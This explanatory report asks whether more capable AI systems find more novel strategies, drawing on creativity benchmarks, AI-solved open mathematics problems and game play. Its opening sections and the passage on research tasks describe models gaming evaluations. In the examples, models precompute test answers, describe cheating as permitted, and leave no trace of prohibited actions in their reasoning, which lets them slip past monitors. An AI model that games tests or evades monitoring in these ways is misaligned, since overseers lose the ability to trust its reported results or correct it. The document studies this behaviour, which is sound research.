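The rules in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* seem accurate for the exploits they cover. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. But a clean sample of 50 is compatible with missed exploits in nearly 6% of unflagged runs, and eight of the 13 models had measured exploit rates below that. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also warns that its rules may not recognise new exploits from future models.

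Neither asking a model about its behavior nor reading its reasoning reliably identifies cheating. AISI found that, when asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some called it permitted. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87%. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%.

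Missed exploits would matter less if detectors missed the same share for every model, but detectors may miss a larger share as models improve. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of those cases, for a measured rate of 9%. If its successor cheats in 15% of runs but the monitor catches only 50% of them, the measured rate falls to 7.5%.

Nobody has measured how large this effect is, but there are signs of it. When peralice first read the runs in which a grader had accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, the accusations looked like grader bugs. On closer inspection, the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models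 misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection.

### How often is not how inventively

An exploit rate counts an old trick and a new one equally, as the example of the invented systems A and B showed. Even an elaborate exploit may rest on a familiar idea. The 2,900-line compiler that Zhao and colleagues describe was a lookup table of known answers. At a coarse level of description, this is the same strategy as copying a single answer into a short program.

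Some of the studies also record what kinds of exploit the models used. In AISI's tests, the OpenAI models mostly searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the task, while the Claude models more often got around restrictions on their test environment. Models often tried several methods across the evaluation, and sometimes more than one in a single run. These categories show that two models with similar exploit rates can behave very differently, but they are too broad to measure a model's range of strategies. AISI also did not check whether any method was new.

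A model can also raise its exploit rate by repeating the same exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games. Models often needed several games to discover the loophole, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Counting the games with an exploit would therefore count a single discovery many times.

Exploit rates count cheating, so they leave out new techniques that models invent to complete a task as assigned. In December 2026, AISI reported on a test in which models had to break into a simulated company network. Its designers had hardened the network against attack and had not planted any route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports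 that the newer models devised new techniques and ran experiments to test their ideas, which AISI had not seen on its earlier simulated networks. A configuration error also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended, so their success was not due to ingenuity alone.

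## Tests of novelty in working solutions

Several studies have tried to score novelty directly to find out whether working strategies become more novel or more varied as AI systems become more capable. The value of their evidence depends largely on whether the scores reflect new ideas or only new wording.

### How researchers score novelty

A common method uses embeddings, in which a neural network turns each solution into a vector, a long list of numbers. Solutions with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two solutions is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical solutions have a distance of 0.

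A cruder method counts shared fragments of text. The word "return" contains the four-character fragments *retu*, *etur* and *turn*. "Returns" contains those and *urns*. The two words share three of four fragments, so their distance is 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. This method is exact and takes little compute, but renaming every variable in a program would raise the program's score without changing what it does.

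Both methods need something to compare a solution with. To measure H-novelty, Bhushan and colleagues compared agents' solutions with human ones. They first had a language model summarise all the code, so that coding style would matter less. They then used embeddings to find the human solutions most similar to each agent's, and had GPT-5 rate the agent's approach against them on a scale from 0 to 4.

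People or models can also judge novelty directly. Bhushan and colleagues had three annotators rate how much each of 300 agent attempts differed from earlier attempts in the same run. GPT-5 agreed most closely with the annotators' ratings, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the embedding distance to the most similar earlier attempt and 0.54 for a smaller judge model, GPT-OSS-120B.

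### New ideas or new wording

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested several scores on examples they had already sorted into creative and uncreative. One score, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text consists of word sequences that don't appear in a large collection of web pages. Another came from a language model acting as judge. In each cell below, the set labelled creative comes first.

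| Material | Creativity Index | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Film plots: written by people or by language models | 0.72 and 0.53 | 2.69 and 2.02 |
| Practical problems: unconventional or conventional solutions | 0.76 and 0.75 | 3.02 and 2.60 |
| Research papers: accepted or rejected by a conference | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2.84 and 2.85 |

The index separated creative from less creative work only for the film plots. But people wrote all the plots labelled creative and language models wrote all the others, so the index may have detected who wrote a plot rather than how creative it was. The practical problems are a better test because Lu and colleagues rephrased both sets of solutions in the same style, which left the idea as the main difference. The index hardly changed. The research papers are the weakest test because acceptance by a conference is a poor measure of creativity, even among papers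 with similar scores for soundness and presentation.

The model judge did better on the practical problems, but when it assessed the same item three times, its verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. Bhushan and colleagues had a steadier judge, whose correlation with human judgments stayed at 0.68 or above when they removed parts of its instructions. This may be because their judge was asked whether an attempt differed from particular earlier attempts, which is an easier question than whether something is creative.

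### Larger models are more often right

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores novelty in programs, where software can check whether a solution works. It has 1,859 problems in two parts. In the combination part, a solution has to merge code from different fields, and its novelty is its average distance from the programs it draws on. In the exploration part, the problem bans techniques that an earlier solution used, and a solution's novelty is its distance from one written without the ban.

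The creativity score is

creativity = average of (quality × novelty),

where quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The novelty of program *u* relative to program *v* is

*N*(*u*, *v*) = [1 − cos(*e*ᵤ, *e*ᵥ)] + [1 − shared fragments / all fragments],

where *e*ᵤ and *e*ᵥ are the programs' embeddings and the fragments are runs of four characters. Multiplying means that a routine program scores low however well it works, and a strange program that fails scores nothing.

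Wang and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models passed more often, while novelty fell or levelled off. The creativity score still rose, mainly because more programs worked. Suppose, for illustration, that quality rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while novelty falls from 1.0 to 0.8, and that working programs are as novel as the rest. Creativity then rises from 0.20 to 0.48. Someone could correctly report either that the larger model is more than twice as creative or that it is a fifth less novel.

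The third of the four claims is about strategies that work, but Wang and colleagues average novelty over all programs, including failures, which may be far from the standard solution because they are wrong. Since quality is either 0 or 1, dividing the creativity score by the pass rate gives the average novelty of the programs that passed. The published results allow this calculation for two models.

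| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| **Combination** | | |
| Pass rate | 9.2% | 36.4% |
| Novelty of all programs | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Novelty of passing programs | 1.82 | 1.40 |
| **Exploration** | | |
| Pass rate | 4.1% | 23.5% |
| Novelty of all programs | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Novelty of passing programs | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Gemini is the stronger model, and its programs are more novel on average in both parts. But among working programs, Gemini's are less novel in the combination part and about twice as novel in the exploration part. Two models from different developers are too few to show a trend, but the combination result shows that counting only working programs can reverse which model ranks as more novel. The decline in Qwen2.5's novelty may therefore partly reflect fewer errors.

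Wang and colleagues also checked whether the novelty score responds to edits that don't change what a program does. Renaming a variable moved the embedding by 0.0008 and reformatting moved it by 0.0045, compared with an average distance of 0.081 between different models' solutions to the same problem. Adding a long comment moved it by 0.033, about 40% of that average.

The other half of the formula may be a bigger problem because it compares text fragments and so measures differences in wording by design. If embeddings of two solutions to the same problem typically differ by only about 0.08, most of the 0.47 and 0.63 in the exploration part must come from this half. Still, when human experts ranked a sample for creativity, their ranking had a correlation of 0.78 with the automatic one.

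One of the benchmark's own examples shows what a high score can mean. The problem asks for the largest number of hamburgers a budget allows and bans binary search, the usual method of repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. The model instead used a different algorithm, which started from an overestimate and stepped down by a trillion at a time, then by a hundred billion, and so on down to steps of one.

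The other problem is to produce a table of Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures without loops or the usual factor of 5/9. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the factor as 1/3 + 2/9 and replaced the loop with a function that calls itself. That sum is still 5/9, so under a coarse description the method hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues, however, present the solution as deep restructuring, and its novelty score was 0.40.

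In both cases the model looked for another method because the problem banned the obvious one. The exploration score therefore measures how well a model finds an alternative when it has to, and is weak evidence of whether it would choose an unusual strategy unprompted. Switching on a model's reasoning mode improved its exploration score considerably but made almost no difference to combination.

### Creativity scores and general ability

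*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether creativity scores measure something other than general ability, which ordinary capability benchmarks already measure. It scored 83 models on 67 sets of text tasks covering brainstorming, problem solving, science, stories, figurative language and humour. A single factor explained 81.5% of the variation across these six areas, so a model that scored high in one usually scored high in the others. The factor was related to general knowledge and reasoning but separable from both.

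In another test, telling a model to "be creative" raised its creativity scores far more than turning on its reasoning did. Changing the instruction can't make a model more capable, so low scores partly reflect what models do by default.

Creativity can be separable from capability without being independent of it. The leading models also ranked highest for creativity, so the result is compatible with creativity rising with capability. But it can't show that novelty rises, because Beaty and colleagues kept each benchmark's own scoring rule, and creativity tasks usually reward quality as well as originality. Better writing or more correct answers alone could therefore raise a model's score, as they did for Qwen2.5.

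The single-factor finding is also recent, and not every study supports it. CreativityPrism, an earlier and smaller benchmark, tested 17 models on nine tasks and found that scores correlated less between areas than within them.

### How rare new approaches are in the best solutions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, looked for novelty in longer tasks. Seven models each made three attempts at each of 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as speeding up a program or training a small model, with between 2 and 12 hours per attempt. The researchers analysed each model's highest-scoring attempt at each task, for a total of 252 solutions.

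Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories, using the changes to the code and the agent's own notes. The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), stacked several known techniques on top of each other. The researchers then reviewed every solution that Opus 4.8 had labelled a novel approach, and kept the label for three:

- GLM-5.2 designed a circuit that compares numbers without using any spare bits.

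- Kimi K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the parts of the picture were moving.

- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier by flipping as few bits as possible, and found a few in one type of layer that acted as a bottleneck.

Li and colleagues say that all three used familiar components in a way that standard approaches to the task don't suggest. They compared each solution with the standard technique for its task. Kimi's solution, the second case, might not have seemed new to a specialist in compression, because engineers have estimated motion in video for decades in order to compress it.

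Three in 252 is 1.2%. If the solutions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 3.4%. All seven models worked on the same tasks, so the solutions are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is probably larger.

None of the three novel solutions came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which had the highest scores when only each model's best attempts count. This is only weak evidence that stronger models are less inventive, because all three would have come from the other five models about 36% of the time if every solution were equally likely to be novel. The ranking also depends on the measure, since GLM-5.2 scores higher than GPT-5.5 when all three attempts count.

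Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the evaluation. GPT-5.5 produced eight of them, compared with about two if the seven models had produced equal shares. Li and colleagues conclude that agents that depart from standard techniques are more likely to find a loophole than a new method.

The comparison is less straightforward than it looks because the judge was instructed never to count an exploit as novel, however clever. For example, one task was to measure how much the two strings in each of a million pairs differ, as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out how the test generated its random pairs, regenerated them all during the warm-up, and calculated the answers before the clock started. This was effective, and the people who wrote the test may well not have foreseen it. Some of the 16 exploits might meet the definition of an inventive strategy used here, but nobody compared them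 with known exploits.

The count of three may be too low for other reasons. The judge had instructions to choose a conventional category when in doubt, and Li and colleagues describe a manual review only for solutions it had called novel, so the review would not have caught novel solutions that the judge missed. They also looked only at top-scoring attempts, which excludes new ideas that did not yet work well. The count of 16 comes from the model judge alone.

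### Further from human solutions, but not better

Bhushan and colleagues studied machine-learning competitions, where human solutions provide a much richer reference set than a description of the standard technique. Their detailed results support a narrower claim than the headline finding mentioned earlier, that agents' solutions were more novel than medal winners' but performed worse.

| Solutions | Average novelty (0 to 4) | Runs that reached medal level |
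|---|---|---|
| Human, bronze medal | 0.29 | – |
| Human, silver medal | 0.52 | – |
| Human, gold medal | 0.74 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.42 | 21.3% |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 | – |

Only GPT-5's solutions were clearly more novel than the gold medallists'. Qwen3-32B's solutions did not differ significantly from the medallists' in novelty, including when the model ran in another agent framework, where it averaged 0.80.

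The human figures may also be low because people wrote the medal-winning notebooks after each competition had closed, when they could read the rankings and everything that others had shared. People who build on known good solutions will look less original than people who work without them.

The last row is a check on the novelty scale. Bhushan and colleagues took sensible solutions to one competition and rated them as if they were answers to another. These got the highest novelty ratings, although they would be useless. A high rating therefore shows that a solution differs from human work, but the performance score is needed to tell whether the difference is useful.

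Human gold medallists were more original than silver medallists, who were more original than bronze medallists. Within the agents' runs, novelty and success did not go together. For GPT-5, the correlation between changes in novelty (measured as P-novelty) and changes in performance from one attempt to the next was −0.02. In one run, on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, GPT-5 reached the top novelty rating on its fourth attempt, then kept refining the same approach even though it got the same accuracy six times in a row.

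GPT-5 did better than Qwen3-32B on both novelty and medals, which fits the claim that novelty rises with capability but seems at odds with the Qwen2.5 result. The two models also differ in size, developer and training, so comparing them can't settle whether the claim is true.

### The level of description changes the ranking

*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a novelty score depends on the level of description. Six models each made 100 successive changes to a program that trains a small language model, and kept the changes that improved it. The researchers' fine description counted a change as new if the model making it had not yet set the same variables to the same values. Their coarse description counted it as new only if the model had not yet changed that variable or combination of variables.

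| Model | New under the fine description | New under the coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 22% |

GPT-5.5 ties for first place under one description and comes last under the other. It rarely repeated itself exactly, but it kept adjusting the same variables, once for 13 changes in a row. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also narrow, but because it often switched to something else and then went back to variables it had already tried.

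The coarse measure seems more closely related to success. Its correlation with the final improvement was 0.79, but with six models and one task the p-value is 0.063, so the correlation could plausibly be due to chance. Changes that tried a new variable or combination give some further support, since they made up 37% of all changes and produced 63% of the improvement. But early changes are more likely both to be new and to find easy gains, which could explain part of this difference.

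Zhao and colleagues also report H-novelty of 85% to 94% for the four models whose reasoning they could read. These figures mean little because an idea counted as historically new unless the model's reasoning included a specific outside source for it. A textbook technique would therefore count as new if the textbook wasn't mentioned.

### Range across many answers

A system can produce ideas that each look original but keep repeating the same few. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by asking a model the same open-ended question several times and counting the answers that differ in substance. The 20 models tested gave much less varied answers than human writers did. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, which matches the pattern in Qwen2.5's programs.

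*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that, on open-ended questions from real users, individual models repeated themselves and models from different developers gave strikingly similar answers. If that is right, running several companies' models on a task may add fewer new strategies than one would expect.

Research ideas show a similar pattern. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave agents shared starting papers in many fields and examined the resulting ideas as a set. The ideas were coherent and grounded in the literature, but together they did not appear to expand the frontier of exploration substantially, which reading them one at a time would not have revealed.

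These studies mostly measure how varied models' answers are when nobody asks for variety. *NoveltyBench* got more distinct answers by showing a model its previous answers and asking for a different one. Tests without such prompts can therefore understate the range of answers a model can produce, and a fair comparison between models has to include them. Variety in stories or suggestions is also only indirect evidence about strategies for reaching a goal, where most possible answers would fail.

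### Whether reasoning training adds solutions

The dispute over reasoning training is about tasks with right answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began it with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reasoning training by pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when *k* was large.

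A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the original model can solve 90 of 100 problems, but succeeds on each of those 90 in only 2% of attempts. The trained model can solve only 70, but succeeds on each of them in 80% of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 56% |
| 256 | 89.5% | 70% |

In this example, training made 70 solutions far more reliable, but the model lost 20 others. Yue and colleagues argued that real reasoning training similarly makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, while narrowing its range. They found that learning from a stronger model's worked answers could add new solutions.

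Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, especially when the answer is a short number. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained model kept an advantage at large *k*.

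Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. This is better evidence that training added new solutions, though a finite number of failures can't distinguish a solution the original model could never produce from one it would produce very rarely.

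Both sides could be right, since they may be describing different amounts and kinds of training. Whether training creates a strategy or makes an existing one more common also matters less to anyone who runs a model only a few times. If a model uses a strategy once in 100,000 attempts, designers are unlikely to see it. If training raises that frequency to one in ten, the strategy will surprise people just as much as one that training created.

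Pass@*k* also counts only how many problems a model solves. A model gets the same score whether it solves 70 problems by one method or by five, so neither side's results directly measure whether reasoning training widens or narrows the range of strategies a model can use.

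## Solutions to open problems and new play in games

Unsolved problems avoid two weaknesses of the novelty tests. A model can't succeed by repeating a published solution, because there should be none, and nobody has to judge whether an answer looks creative, because a proof is either valid or invalid. If systems become more inventive as they become more capable, newer ones should solve problems that older ones couldn't, and some of the solutions should use methods that nobody had tried. Counting the solved problems is much easier than establishing whether the methods are new.

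### Sixty-eight problems on the same budget

A company that announces an AI solution to an open problem often leaves out how many other problems the model failed to solve, what the attempts cost and how much people helped. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark that supplies this information. Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems Erdős posed, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. He selected 68 conjectures from these that he considered especially difficult and interesting.

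Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It worked without human help or internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers offline. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts only proofs of exactly the stated conjecture and rejects added assumptions, so a model can't pass by proving something easier.

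A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 10%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, but a model that solved none could still have a true rate as high as about 5%. On these totals alone, Astra's lead over any one of the other models could be luck. If Astra and another model were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both a quarter of the time.

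Astra's success is unlikely to be luck, because it held up in repeat attempts. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, later ran Astra again with varied setups and larger budgets. Astra solved the same two conjectures in all eight further attempts, and none of these solutions cost more than $300. The other four models had made eight attempts in total at these conjectures, and all failed. Astra therefore had an advantage on these two problems, but two problems are too few to show how general that advantage is.

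Part of the advantage may also come from skill at writing Lean. A model can find a correct argument and run out of money before formalising it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the model's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, for more than $220,000 in computing. The benchmark run had cost about $20,000.

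| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 74: colouring infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
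| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | One proof only |
| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | One proof only |

The last column comes close to measuring repertoire. Conjecture 126 concerns how many primes divide at least one of the pairwise sums of *n* whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán proved that this number is at least a constant times log *n*, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra's attempts produced three proofs that appear to be distinct, with lower bounds proportional to *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2).

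So a single system can solve an open problem in several ways. The result can't show that more capable systems find a wider range of solutions, because the weaker models produced no proofs to compare. Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that they counted the arguments after only a superficial look, and that mathematicians can reasonably disagree about when two proofs are the same.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

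On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of these families and special cases for another 27%. If all the claims hold, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or just under 6% of those it attempted.

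Mathematicians are still checking OpenAI's results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because one contained a sign error in an argument that the other two reused, and it revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors among the rest, some possibly serious.

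A valid Lean proof establishes only the theorem written in the code. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the manuscript's main theorem, according to a November post by the Xena Project, a mathematics blog, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result.

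Some important claims have been neither proved in Lean nor checked by people. A late-November summary of a Financial Times article, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), describes the manuscript on a special case of the Hodge conjecture as still unverified. A number theorist whose work the manuscript simplifies said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

The model behind the manuscripts had already produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI then described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Its results overlap with Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. This suggests that more capable models keep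 solving more problems, but OpenAI did not run its model under Epoch's budget or rules.

### Search around the model

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models do only part of the searching. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator runs each version, and a database keeps promising ones to include in later prompts. The cycle can repeat thousands of times.

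AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice and needs 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

Novikov and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Results on their test problems got worse when they switched off the evolutionary cycle, and also when they used only a small language model, so the discoveries depended on both the model and the search. A better search procedure could produce new results from an unchanged model, so a study of capability has to use the same search procedure for every model.

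This approach suits problems whose answer is an object that software can score, such as an algorithm or an arrangement of points. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. The more recent successes therefore extend beyond problems where a program can try candidates and keep the best.

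### Overlooked answers and neglected problems

A problem listed as unsolved may already have a solution that nobody connected with it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. An overlooked solution is less likely for the 68 conjectures, because mathematicians have studied most of them intensively in recent decades.

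Published papers, like the competition notebooks described earlier, are an incomplete record of what people have tried. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

Other problems stayed open because few people had worked on them. Adamczewski and Bloom note that many of the Erdős problems AI systems had solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple modifications of known techniques. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 formalised statements of Erdős problems, without selecting for difficulty, and it resolved nine. Its success rate of 2.5% is close to Astra's 2.9%, but the achievements are very different.

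Neglect of the problems can't explain all five of Astra's solutions. Erdős and Vera Sós posed conjecture 548 in 1962, and mathematicians later proved many special cases. Astra's full proof is short and uses a familiar technique, counting the same collection of objects in two ways, but mathematicians had not found this particular count in decades of work on the conjecture.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The problem may have stayed open for lack of labour. The physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity, and believes that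 ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result after checking the theorem statement in its Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, objects that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence that the official problem statement excludes. The two sides disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question, which Lean can't check.

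### New results from known methods

A proof of a new theorem can rely entirely on existing techniques. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean has checked it and considers it correct. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, nevertheless called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built.

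One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had already proved a weaker statement, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues say the manuscript introduces a new sieve (a method for counting numbers such as primes) but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. They quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. So the result could surprise an expert even though much of the method was familiar.

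Human mathematicians also combine known methods, so a proof can use familiar methods and still be inventive. Whether it seems inventive depends on the level at which it is described, as it did for Erdős's grid and the model's number fields. Judging this also takes expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously hard problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed, and that this can be hard to distinguish from a significant new idea. They have not yet made that judgement for Astra's five solutions.

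### What the solutions cost

Spending makes systems even harder to compare. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) would cost roughly $2,000, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Epoch spent more than a hundred times as much to get five solutions from a version of the same model. But Epoch's total includes every failed attempt and writing Lean, while OpenAI's estimate covers finding the solutions that worked.

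OpenAI says the average result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. It also told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

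The same system also solves more problems when more money is spent on it. Astra disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, but Epoch didn't count it because the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. Extra attempts raised Astra's total from two to five. Epoch did not report similar attempts for the other models, so the fair comparison is Astra's two solutions against their zero.

### New moves in Go and chess

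In games such as Go and chess, the rules are fixed, the winner is clear, and a large record of human play exists for comparison. The best-known unexpected move is move 37 in the second of AlphaGo's five games against Lee Sedol, played in March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would rarely have played in that position. DeepMind had trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks to predict human moves, and this network estimated the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search rated the move above more conventional ones, and AlphaGo won the game.

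The estimate is better evidence than a commentator's astonishment because the network produced it without knowing how the game would turn out. But it covers only one move, which became famous because it worked. Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Wired, 2016) that Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo also gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance. So a player doesn't have to be superhuman to find a brilliant and improbable move.

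A later program, AlphaGo Zero, gives better evidence of a trend. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it only by having it play against itself. As it improved, it first rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were previously unknown.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 to study how such programs affected people. It judged each move by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chances of winning after that move with the chances after the program's own choice, which required simulating 58 billion game patterns.

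Human decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unobserved moves more often, and those moves became more strongly associated with good decisions. Some players presumably copied such moves from the programs rather than inventing them. The results support the idea that people could learn something new from the programs, but the study measures novelty in human play and doesn't compare weaker programs with stronger ones.

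Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn ideas from inside a program. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, they studied AlphaZero, which DeepMind had trained to play chess through self-play. They searched its internal activity for concepts, meaning directions in that activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests:

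- Training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept had to improve its choices in other positions where the concept applied.

- The concept had to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's activity on its own games than from its activity on human games.

The researchers then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on these concepts. The grandmasters first solved some unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. The study had only four players, and practice or differences between the puzzles could explain part of the gain. The result still suggests that AlphaZero's play contained useful ideas that were unfamiliar to some of the world's best players.

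### More solutions or newer methods

The evidence from mathematics clearly supports the claim that more capable systems solve more open problems. The evidence that their methods are more novel is much weaker, because nobody has classified the methods of less and more capable systems by the same standard.

The number of new methods can grow without any change in how inventive a system is. Suppose an older system solves 20 problems, one of them by a new method, and its successor solves 200, ten of them by new methods. The successor has produced ten times as many new methods, but the share of solutions that use one is 5% for both systems. If only four of the successor's solutions used a new method, the number would still have risen, but the share would have fallen to 2%. Both cases are plausible, because new approaches were rare among the best solutions in the AI research tasks described earlier.

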